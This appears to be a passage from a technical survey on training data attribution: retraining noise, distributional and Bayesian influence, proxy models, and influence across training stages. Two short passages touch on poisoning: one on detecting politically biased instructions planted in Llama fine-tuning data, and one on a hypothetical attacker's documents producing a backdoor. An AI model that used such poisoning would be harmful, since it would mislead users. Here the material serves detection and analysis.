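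Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared the average over 20 models with the average over a separate set of 20. The table gives rank correlations.

| Score | Digits, two single runs | Digits, two averages of 20 | Letters, two single runs | Letters, two averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
| Influence functions | 0.035 | −0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
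| TracIn | 0.746 | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.604 | 0.749 | 0.937 | 0.981 |
| Representer point selection | 0.935 | 0.995 | 0.857 | 0.939 |

Averaging made the stable scores more stable but barely changed the other two. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that leave-one-out retraining is therefore not a gold standard for judging attribution methods. The calculation above suggests a simpler explanation, that 20 runs were far too few.

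Mlodozeniec and colleagues found evidence for that explanation. They trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete, removed single training examples, and compared the outputs predicted by attribution with those of retrained networks. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but when they compared averages across seeds, it rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds. The seeds for the original and retrained networks were independent, so the result did not rely on matching individual runs. In their view, leave-one-out retraining is noisy but still works. Noise in the retrained models may also have caused some of the low correlations that Bae and colleagues explained by a difference between two what-if questions.

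Li, Le and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a language model in *LoRIF*. Their method stores a compressed version of each example's gradient so that influence functions need fewer resources. To test it, they took 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and chose 50 at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all the passages and once with each of the 50 removed in turn, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and data order. Removing a passage made its batch one passage smaller, so later batches did not shift.

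They averaged the measured changes in loss over the seeds and the attribution scores over the 50 models that had seen all the data. For each of 487 queries, they ranked the 50 passages once by each average. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores larger gradients without this compression.

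Single passages have average effects on a language model that attribution can partly predict, at least when there are only a thousand training passages. The correlation is only moderate, and it doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from errors in the scores and how much from noise that remains after 50 seeds. Comparing the effects measured on one half of the seeds with those measured on the other half would help separate the two. The confidence intervals are also too narrow for claims about passages in general, because Li and colleagues resampled the queries but not the 50 deleted passages. In a pretraining dataset of billions of passages, each effect would probably be far smaller, and measuring it this way would take far more runs.

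### Comparing whole distributions of outcomes

An average can hide changes that matter. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's distributional influence as the difference between two probability distributions, that of a measurement over runs with the example and that over runs without it. There are several ways to measure the difference, and they propose three:

- Mean influence is the average with the example minus the average without it, which is expected influence under another name.
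- Variance influence is the variance without the example minus the variance with it.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions. For a single number such as a loss, one can sort the outcomes of equally many runs from each side, pair them off in order, and take the root-mean-square gap.

Suppose four runs on the full data each assign a probability of 0.5 to the right answer to a query. Removing example A raises the probability to 0.6 in every run. Removing example B lowers it to 0.1 in two runs and raises it to 0.9 in the other two.

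| Example removed | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

B has no influence when measured by the mean, but it has four times as much influence as A when measured by the Wasserstein distance. That distance doesn't show whether the change is for better or worse.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem, where networks fitted a curve through numbered data points. Point 30 had the largest mean influence on the prediction at a chosen input, while point 31 had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing point 31 changed the average prediction only modestly, but it made the curves vary much more between runs, an effect that mean influence does not measure.

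They also used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal from the training data would make a measurement vary less between runs without changing its average much. Retraining without those digits confirmed the prediction. A developer who wants repeatable training could use this method to choose which examples to remove.

It is harder to say how often the choice of measure matters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 20 deletions, each removing a random tenth of the data. They retrained 50 times after each deletion and ranked the deletions by each measure. On the concrete data, the top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% on average. For mean and variance influence, the overlap was 8%, about what chance would give. The figures for handwritten digits were 54% and 11%. These overlaps are crude because the top tenth of 20 deletions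 is only two, but the full rankings show the same pattern. Adding up how many places each deletion moves between two rankings gives about 133 if the rankings are unrelated. On the concrete data, the total was 27 for mean and Wasserstein influence and 130 for mean and variance influence.

The usual LDS tests only whether a method predicts changes in the mean. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues scored methods on predicting changes in variance, all but unrolled differentiation did poorly. Influence functions can evidently find some digits that affect the variance, but they don't rank deletions well by their effect on it.

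### Influence functions without a single minimum

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the influence-function formula in a way that allows each run to end in a minimum of its own. They start from the rule for unrolled differentiation, where s is the parameters' response to an example's weight:

new s = (I − ηH) × old s − ηg

If a run settles into a minimum, H and g stop changing, apart from differences between batches that average out as the learning rate shrinks. The rule leaves s unchanged when Hs = −g, so s = −H⁻¹g, which is the influence function. With one parameter, a curvature of 2, a gradient of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the rule becomes new s = 0.8 × old s − 0.1. Starting from zero, s goes to −0.1, −0.18 and −0.244, and approaches −0.5, which equals −H⁻¹g.

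Their theorem doesn't require convexity, but the learning rate must shrink on a suitable schedule, and the run must converge fast enough to a local minimum. If it converges to a saddle point, s generally grows without limit. The minimum may have flat directions, as neural networks' minima usually do, as long as the example's gradient doesn't point along them and the curvature in every other direction is bounded away from zero. Influence functions leave out the part of s in the flat directions, which can depend on the whole history of the run. In an experiment on the concrete data, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached about 0.9 late in training, and the omitted part had almost no effect on the predictions.

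Under these conditions, one can train many models with different seeds, shift each by its own influence-function estimate, and get an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would produce. Unlike the PBRF, this interpretation of influence functions for neural networks does describe retraining. It applies best to small models trained to convergence. A large language model whose training stops well before a minimum doesn't meet the conditions.

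A second result starts from a formula for how likely each parameter setting is:

probability of θ ∝ exp(−β × J(θ))

This is a Boltzmann distribution, where J is the average training loss and a larger β concentrates the probability on settings with lower loss. Gradient descent with a particular kind of added noise ends up sampling from it, and ordinary training is similar but not identical to that process. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, as β grows, the influence function gives the best small shift of each model for turning the distribution with an example into the one without it. One assumption is that the example has the same loss at every global minimum. This excludes an important case, in which removing an example makes one minimum better than another and more runs end up there. A small shift of each model can't describe runs that move from one minimum to a distant one.

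The Bayesian influence function uses the same kind of distribution but doesn't shift any models. It is the rate at which the average of a measurement m over the distribution changes as an example z gains weight. Differentiating that average gives

rate of change = −β × covariance of m and the loss on z

Extra weight on z makes parameter settings with a low loss on z more probable. If m tends to be high in those settings, its average rises. Removing z from a set of N examples changes the average of m by approximately β/N times the covariance between m and the loss on z. Estimating this covariance requires samples of the parameters but no Hessian.

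For the numbers 0, 0 and 6, the distribution is a bell curve around 2 with variance 1/β. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 6 is −4/β, so the estimated effect of removing the 6 is −4/3, the same as the influence function gives. The two methods can differ for other measurements. For half the squared distance from 2, the influence function gives zero because the slope of that measurement at 2 is zero. The Bayesian version gives 1/(6β) because removing the 6 also lets θ spread out more. At β = 3 this is 1/18, far below the true change of about 2, because both methods describe only the effect of small changes in the 6's weight.

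Nguyen and colleagues also call their approach Bayesian, but they represent the distribution with networks they trained using different seeds and batches. Methods that sample parameters near one finished model describe only the region around that model, and training with other seeds may produce models far outside it.

### Whether one ranking can summarize the differences

Panda and colleagues describe two suspect training examples. Removing the first always adds 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, while removing the second adds 1 point in a tenth of runs, so both removals add 0.1 points on average. If accuracy is otherwise the same in every run, the Wasserstein influence is 0.1 for the first and √(0.1 × 1²), or about 0.32, for the second.

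With a single retraining, removing either suspect gives the same expected gain, so removing the first is better only for a developer who wants a sure gain. With ten retrainings after removing the second, the chance that at least one model gains the extra point is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A developer who keeps the best model can therefore expect to gain 0.65 points by removing the second suspect, against 0.1 by removing the first. If the model needs another half point to be good enough to release, only removing the second can help. Nguyen and colleagues note that, in general, random quantities have no built-in order.

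Panda and colleagues nevertheless argue that machine learning has a single natural ranking. They define influence through a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether to delete an example, trains a model, and shows an observer only a measurement such as the loss on a query. The observer then guesses whether the example was deleted. A false alarm is guessing that it was when it wasn't, and a miss is failing to detect a deletion. The example is influential to the extent that the observer can keep both errors rare.

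For every false-alarm rate there is a lowest possible miss rate, and together these form a trade-off curve. Panda and colleagues compare this curve with that of two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. If the curves match, μ summarizes the example's influence, and a sign shows its direction:

μ = z(1 − false-alarm rate) − z(miss rate)

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 50% give μ = 1.64 − 0 = 1.64.

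The example of the two suspects shows what can go wrong. Suppose accuracy also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as in Jordan's longest configuration, and this noise is normally distributed. Whenever accuracy exceeds some threshold, the observer guesses that a deletion took place.

| False-alarm rate | First deletion detected | Second deletion detected | μ for the first | μ for the second |
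|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| 20% | 43% | 28% | 0.67 | 0.26 |

An observer who rarely risks a false alarm finds the second suspect more influential than the first, while a less cautious observer finds the opposite. The second suspect has no single μ, so the definition alone doesn't rank them.

To restore a single μ for each example, Panda and colleagues use a version of the central limit theorem. Training consists of many small steps, and each reveals a little about whether the example was in the training data. They argue that when many such steps combine, the trade-off curve approaches that of two bell curves, which one μ can describe. Their proof uses methods from differential privacy, the study of how much a program's output can reveal about one person's data.

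The proof doesn't establish this for finished models. The theorem about combining steps gives only an upper limit on an example's influence, because an observer who saw every step could learn more than one who sees only the final model. Upper limits can't rank examples by their actual influence, since two examples with limits of 3 and 2 could have influences of 1 and 1.5. The theorem also requires symmetric trade-off curves and many steps that each reveal very little, but if a document appears only once in a single pass through the data, most of its direct effect comes from one step. If the conclusion held for every finished model, the second suspect could not exist, because its effect is not a shifted bell curve.

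Even where the conclusion holds, it may add little. If a query's loss follows a bell curve whose width is the same with or without any given example, μ is the change in the mean divided by that width. Ranking examples by μ for that query then gives the same order as ranking them by expected influence. The guessing game adds information beyond the mean only when the distributions differ in shape, which is also when we must choose a false-alarm rate to get a single ranking.

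Panda and colleagues make such a choice in their algorithm, f-INE, which reports the value of μ with the largest magnitude over all thresholds. This favours rare, large effects. f-INE uses a single training run. At intervals during the run, it computes the dot product of the query's gradient with the average gradient of a batch that includes the example, and does the same with a batch that leaves it out. It treats the two resulting lists as samples from the two distributions. The values in each list vary mainly because they come from different moments of one run, so they can stand in for values from different seeds only if variation within a run resembles variation between seeds.

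The scores can still help detect poisoned data. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data that included 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS, a relative of TracIn that averages gradient similarities. Over the whole dataset, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three seeds than LESS's did, relative to their size. One subtly biased story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. Its similarity to the query was unremarkable on average but unusually high at a few points in training. On mislabelled digits, f-INE did only 0.05% better than TracIn. These tests don't check whether μ matches the difference between models retrained with and without an example.

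### When averages are true of the model in hand

An average over runs describes a training procedure, not a particular model, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need a score specific to one run. As a compromise, Nguyen and colleagues suggest treating the existing model as fixed and only the retrained ones as random. But every example's score would then include the effect of chance on the existing model. If that model is one of the 36.2% that classify Jordan's photograph correctly, removing an irrelevant training example and retraining with new seeds would lower the share of correct answers from 1 to about 0.36. Even an irrelevant example would therefore seem to be worth about 0.64. The ranking of examples might still be correct, but the sizes of their scores would be meaningless.

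Comparing whole distributions has the same problem. Suppose half of all seeds produce a model that answers some query correctly, and deleting a cake recipe from the data reverses the result for every seed. Half of the models are correct either way, so the recipe's mean, variance and Wasserstein influence are all zero, even though every model's answer depended on it.

Zero is arguably the better answer here, because the recipe taught the models nothing about the query and only changed which seeds happened to do well on it. Averaging over seeds cancels these chance effects, while a document that teaches something relevant should shift the outcomes in a consistent direction. With enough runs, expected influence can therefore distinguish the effect of what a document teaches from chance.

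Averages can also support a claim about one model when the effect is large compared with the background rate. Suppose that 10 of every 100 seeds produce a backdoor when the training data includes an attacker's documents, and 2 of every 100 do when it doesn't. At most 2 of those 10 seeds would still produce the backdoor without the documents, so at least 8 depend on them. If an investigator finds the backdoor in a deployed model trained with the documents, and knows nothing else about its seed, there is at least an 80% probability that the model would not have had the backdoor without them. If no seed produces the backdoor without the documents, that probability is 100%.

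The same calculation shows much less about ordinary behaviour. If removing a group of photographs lowered the share of correct networks from 36.2% to 30%, at least 17% of the correct networks (6.2 of every 36.2) would depend on that group. For the other 83%, the averages alone can't show whether the group made a difference. Finding out for a particular network would require retraining it with the same seed but without those photographs.

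## Influence across model sizes, architectures and stages of training

Averaging attribution scores over seeds removes one source of variation, but every run still has the same architecture, size and training schedule. Changing these can change an example's influence even without any randomness. For example, a model with one parameter can be trained on the numbers 0, 0 and 6 used earlier. If training minimizes squared error, the best parameter is the mean, 2, and removing the 6 lowers it to 0. If training minimizes absolute error, the best parameter is the median, which is 0 with or without the 6. The exact influence of the 6 is therefore 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

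Influence in this sense depends on both the dataset and the learner. How much the learner matters in practice is an empirical question, and an important one for anyone who uses a proxy model, which stands in for a model that is inaccessible or takes more compute. If an example's attribution scores agree across two models, its effect probably doesn't depend on whatever distinguishes them. But the models could still represent the example differently, and the scores could agree only because the attribution method makes the same error on both. Disagreement is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because scores for single examples can barely agree between two runs of one architecture that differ only in their seed.

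### Comparing whole datasets with proxy models

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with about 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from sources such as Wikipedia, books and arXiv papers. Selection algorithms produced the other four, including one made up of the text that an algorithm predicted would hurt performance most. Smaller models also trained on less text, so the largest model used 370 times as much compute as the smallest.

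They measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked, for each set, how closely the small models' losses tracked the large models' across the ten training datasets. The correlation was generally high, even when the small model, or proxy, used 175 times less compute than the large one (85 times less, according to an appendix). It was also high on some tests where the proxy's answers were no better than guesses. The smallest proxy was much less reliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, but did well on the other four.

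These correlations compare the effects of whole datasets. Wikipedia could help a small model and a large one by the same amount even if different articles mattered to each. The ten datasets also differed greatly, which makes them easier to rank than the near-identical versions developers often have to choose between.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) included such close comparisons in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* Their 23 datasets differed in source mix, filtering of low-quality text and strictness of duplicate removal. They tuned the large models' training settings separately for each dataset, as developers usually do. When the proxies used standard learning rates, their rankings of the datasets correlated at below 0.75 with the ranking from a large version of GPT-2. With learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for proxies from three families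 of language model.

The learning rate could even reverse a comparison within one small model. A web dataset called DCLM beat a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one common learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one. Wang and colleagues explain such reversals by looking at a single training step:

change in test loss ≈ −η × alignment + ½ × η² × curvature

Here η is the learning rate, alignment is the dot product of the training and test gradients, and curvature is how sharply the test loss bends upwards along the step. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 2 and a curvature of 30, while dataset B has an alignment of 1.5 and a curvature of 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, training on A lowers the test loss by 0.0185 and training on B lowers it by 0.0148. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.125.

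Some apparent effects of model size may therefore be effects of the learning rate. A tiny learning rate avoids this problem, but it leaves only the alignment term, which according to Wang and colleagues mainly reflects how similar the training and test text are. Agreement between models at that learning rate may mostly reflect the same similarity. It is useful for choosing a dataset but provides little evidence of what each model would learn in a normal training run.

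### Scores for single examples

Khaddaj and colleagues used retraining to test whether single-example scores transfer between model sizes, but only for image classifiers. They trained ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, in a range of widths and computed TRAK scores for each width. They then used the scores to predict how the widest network would respond to training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the scores came from a network 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the scores came from networks more than 1,000 times smaller.

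A small proxy's scores were therefore about as useful as the large network's own, but neither set was very accurate. The two sets also need not agree with each other, because predictions whose correlations with the same results are 0.21 and 0.19 can have any correlation with each other from −0.92 to 1. Khaddaj and colleagues do show some test images for which networks of different widths shared many of their most helpful training images. They also acknowledge that more accurate methods might transfer differently.

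In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that changing the architecture made a much larger difference. They imagined an outsider who has the training data but not the trained model, and who must guess how its developer built it. The target was ResNet-9, a small ResNet trained on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They computed TRAK scores from several proxy models and checked them against 50 retrained copies of the target.

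| Proxy | Parameters relative to the target | LDS for the target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.05 |

ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-9 have almost the same number of parameters, but the deeper ResNet-9 follows the target's design more closely and its scores were nearly three times as good. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution is feasible if the outsider knows the architecture family. But "family" has to be narrower than the name suggests, because ResNet-18 is also a ResNet and did worse than a plain convolutional network. Similar networks can also differ as proxies. For a six-layer model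 that generates music, a three-layer version did almost as well as the target's own design (0.45 against 0.46), while a nine-layer version scored only 0.29.

These results could mean that ResNet-18 learns from different photographs than ResNet-9 does, or that TRAK works badly on ResNet-18. If TRAK works badly on ResNet-18, its scores would also fail to predict what happens when ResNet-18 itself is retrained. Testing each proxy's scores on retrained copies of that proxy would help distinguish the two explanations.

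Under either explanation, an outsider, such as a musician trying to trace the output of a commercial system with an undisclosed architecture, cannot tell which proxy to trust. Access to the system's outputs doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues used distillation to train proxies to imitate the target's outputs. The imitation worked, but ResNet-18's LDS rose only from 0.099 to 0.105, so two models can evidently give similar answers while their attribution scores remain very different.

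Zhang and colleagues also computed scores from models that had not yet learned the task. For GPT-2, scores from before fine-tuning predicted the effects of the fine-tuning data slightly better than scores from afterwards, with an LDS of 0.18 against 0.16. Scores from networks with random weights also predicted better than chance. Such scores can predict well because the similarity between two examples affects whether training on one will help with the other. But they cannot reflect anything the model learned from the data, because it had not trained on that data. Scores from two trained models might likewise agree because of similarities between examples that existed before training.

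Some evidence suggests that a language model's size changes which single training examples matter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that the most influential text for small models tended to share words with the query, while for larger models the similarity was more abstract. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the same reliance on shared tokens in a small model, using a different estimator. Even if the most influential examples change with size, results for whole datasets could easily still agree closely across model sizes.

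### How influence changes during training

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that a training example's influence should change most when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. The paper measures influence with the Bayesian influence function, where a positive covariance between the losses on an example and a query means that giving the example more weight lowers the query's loss.

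Suppose that the distribution of parameter settings is split between an old solution, with probability p, and a new one, with probability 1 − p. The covariance then has two parts:

covariance = average covariance within each solution + p(1 − p) × change in the example's loss × change in the query's loss

Both changes are measured from the old solution to the new one. If the example's loss falls by 3 and the query's by 2, the second part is 6p(1 − p). It equals 1.5 when the two solutions are equally likely and 0.06 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. In the middle of the transition, a little extra weight on the example can make the new solution much more likely and so change the query's loss a great deal. If the new solution instead raises the query's loss, the second part becomes negative and the example can switch from helpful to harmful.

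This argument describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its link to gradient descent remains a gap in the theory. They tested its predictions on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network learns broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

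Lee and colleagues retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses on the other objects throughout training. At first the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals and the network still treated them alike. Later the dog made learning about the sparrow harder, because the network also applied what it was learning about mammals to the sparrow. These retraining results don't depend on the Bayesian theory, which is important because they chose the settings of their Bayesian estimate to match the results.

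They then removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 slowed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The sparrow was most sensitive earlier. All these effects are on the loss during the removal. Each object has its own input in this network, so a fully trained network fits the cat perfectly with or without the dog. The dog's leave-one-out influence on the cat would therefore be zero in the finished network, even though the dog affected how quickly the network learned about the cat.

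In a small Pythia language model, opening and closing brackets showed a similar reversal. They helped each other very early in training, then interfered with each other as the model learned to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues also tried changing the course of training in a 3-million-parameter language model. They focused on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". In separate runs with the same starting weights and data order, they multiplied the loss on tokens in such patterns by four for 500 steps, starting at a different point each time.

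Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the ability or prevented it from forming properly. Starting at step 2,000 made little difference, while starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the ability appear much sooner than in an unmodified run. The same extra weight on the same kind of data could therefore hinder or help, depending on when it was applied. All the runs shared one seed, and a tiny change can greatly alter a training run, so some of the differences could be chance. The steady progression from harm to help makes that less likely, but repeating the experiment with other seeds would show whether it is the case.

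*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* provides evidence from much larger models. It scores a training step by how far the step moves a model towards its final parameters:

score = squared distance to the final parameters before the step − squared distance after it

Literature scored relatively well early in training, and science and computing text did better later. The same broad pattern appeared in six sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but several of the changes came earlier in the larger models. A small and a large model compared at the same training step can therefore be at different stages of learning.

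The score also depends on where training ends. If a model's only parameter moves from 2 to 3 and training ends at 6, the squared distance to the final value falls from 16 to 9, so the step scores 7. If training had ended at 2.4, the same step would score −0.2. In a Pythia model, replacing the final checkpoint at step 143,000 with the one at step 140,000 hardly changed the ranking of examples (correlation 0.997), but using a much earlier checkpoint changed it markedly. A TracIn-style score based on the loss on particular kinds of text did not consistently show the shift from literature to science, so the shift may be specific to movement towards the final parameters.

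### Scores from a single checkpoint

A score computed at one checkpoint measures how the model would respond to an example at that point in training. A researcher who scored the dog early in training would conclude that it helps with the sparrow, and one who scored it later would conclude the opposite. Both would be right about their checkpoints, but they couldn't tell from that score alone what the dog had done over the whole run. A full specification of influence therefore includes both when the data change and when someone measures the behaviour.

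TracIn adds up scores from many checkpoints, so opposite effects can cancel out. If an example lowers the query's loss by 4 units early in training and raises it by 4 later, the sum is zero. Lee and colleagues warn that this can hide an example's role in a particular stage of learning. The sum can also misstate the example's effect on the finished model, because TracIn doesn't account for how early effects grow or fade. If only a quarter of the early reduction lasts but the later increase lasts in full, the example leaves the loss 3 units higher.

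A method that carries each example's effect forward to the end of training is the right choice for a developer who wants to predict the finished model's loss, because the prediction should include any cancellation along the way. Someone who wants to know how the model acquired an ability needs scores at several stages, because an example that started the process may have no measurable influence by the end. Those scores are only as reliable as the method that produces them, and each additional checkpoint requires more computation.

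### When different learners should disagree

Different models can learn different things from the same data, so attribution scores that depend on architecture may still reveal facts about learning, contrary to the sceptical argument. Suppose that most training photographs of seabirds show water. One network might recognize seabirds by their shape and another by the water. A training photograph of a seabird on land would then help the first network but hinder the second. An attribution method that gave the photograph the same score for both networks would be wrong about at least one of them.

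*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a model by how the resulting models' predictions rely on the training data, to find features that one uses and the other doesn't. Its case studies examine the effects of data augmentation (training on altered copies of images), pre-training and optimization settings. Park and colleagues explain that the comparison makes sense because each score refers to a particular training example, so it has the same meaning for two networks even if their parameters have nothing in common. In one of the case studies, replacing the original scores with TRAK scores gave similar distinguishing features with a hundredth of the computation.

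This reply is strongest against the sceptic's assumption that the choice of architecture is arbitrary, but it limits what one can say about data in general. Even if ResNet-9 learned something from certain photographs, a general claim that models learn it from those photographs could be false, because that claim should hold for other models too.

The reply also applies only to real differences in influence, not to errors in estimating it. Retraining can distinguish the two. For ResNet-9 and ResNet-18, one could take the photographs that each network's scores rank highest and retrain both networks without each set in turn, averaging over seeds. If each network does worse without its own set than without the other's, the networks do rely on different photographs. If both do worse without the set chosen with ResNet-9, the ResNet-18 scores are probably just less accurate.

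## Whether influential examples contain what the model learned

Retraining can show that a network relied on certain photographs, but not what the network learned from them. People who say that a model learned a fact from certain documents usually mean that the documents helped cause the model's answer and that they state the fact. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the causal relation contributive attribution and the relation of content corroborative attribution. A source corroborates an output if, for example, the output follows from the source's text.

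The training examples that cause an answer need not be the ones that state it. Suppose no training document mentions the composer from the earlier example, but a thousand pages about other people link surnames like his to Hungary. If the model answers "Hungary" because of the surname, those pages caused the answer, although none of them states it. In the earlier case of preemption, the second of two identical pages supported the answer as well as the first but contributed nothing to it. Checking whether the examples on a list state the fact therefore can't establish whether they caused the answer.

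### Removing a pattern and searching for it

Judging influence scores by content requires knowing that the model learned from examples with that content. *Under the Influence* checked this by training one small language model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern. A model passed the test if it gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. When only the model trained on the whole corpus passed, the removed sentences had presumably made the difference, so a good attribution method should find them.

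The study used four patterns:

- Existential "there": "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
- Negative polarity: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".
- Question word order: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".

Each attribution method ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the grammatical sentence than the ungrammatical one. The table gives results for the largest training set, 5.6 billion tokens. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern, averaged over the pairs that only the first model passed.

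| Pattern | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Pairs traced | Precision, gradient similarity | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

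Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so removing the pattern eliminated what the model knew about reflexives. Removal had much less effect on "there", probably because the filter missed some examples. The best precision in the table therefore comes from only 69 pairs.

Keyword search did surprisingly well. The study used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. BM25 had a precision of 100% for reflexives, probably because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive. It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the other two patterns. The influence methods were given an ungrammatical sentence for comparison, which a user would not normally have. Without it, the rankings stayed similar for "there" and question word order, but not for negative polarity and reflexives.

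For facts, the study removed every sentence that named both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. It also removed sentences naming just one of them if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it picked the right answer from a list under three different phrasings. The full model knew 18.8%, or about 113, of the 601 facts with enough support in the general corpus. The model trained without the removed sentences failed on 52 of the facts the full model knew, leaving about 61.

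Overall accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, or about 22 facts, so the second model must also have gained about 30 facts that the first got wrong. The study explains such gains by interference between facts. For instance, removing Warsaw takes away a likely wrong answer to a question about the Czech capital. But the study used only one seed, and the two models saw their data in different orders, so some of the gains and losses could be chance. If so, some of the 52 lost facts had no particular connection to the removed sentences for any attribution method to find.

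Precision for facts was at most 35% on the general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. These figures may understate how well the method works, because the precision score counts sentences that name only one entity as misses, and the removed data included many of them.

Separate evidence suggests that sentences naming a fact's subject but not its object also matter. When *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed only the sentences that named both from a model's Persian training text, the model still gave many correct answers in Persian. Removing every sentence that named the subject lowered one measure of recall from 30.1% to 24.4%, about the same as for an English base model.

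### Sentences that teach a pattern without containing it

The grammar test also counted some useful sentences as misses. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used retraining to test whether such sentences matter. The study covered 15 grammatical patterns, using 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and five models that differed only in their starting weights.

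For each pattern, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for grammatical sentences. From this ranking, they excluded every sentence their filters recognized as containing the pattern. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model with the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they deleted equally large groups chosen at random or by keyword search. They trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed.

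Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every pattern in all five models, and the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting sentences chosen by keyword search also lowered accuracy less than deleting the influential ones. Deleting the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting those for a different pattern lowered it by 0.3, so the influential sentences were not just good examples of English in general.

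Many of the influential sentences contained part of the relevant pattern. One of the 15 patterns requires a reflexive to agree with the subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a subject and a reflexive but no relative clause between them. Dai and colleagues counted how many of a pattern's structural conditions each sentence met. Across the 11 patterns where they could make this comparison, influential sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. The influential sentences' vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test sentences than the random sentences' vocabulary was.

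For five patterns, Dai and colleagues also deleted 60,000 random sentences that contained the pattern. This generally did less damage than deleting the influential sentences that lacked it. But this doesn't show that direct examples are less useful, because they chose one group for its influence and the other at random, and the model could still learn the pattern from the remaining direct examples.

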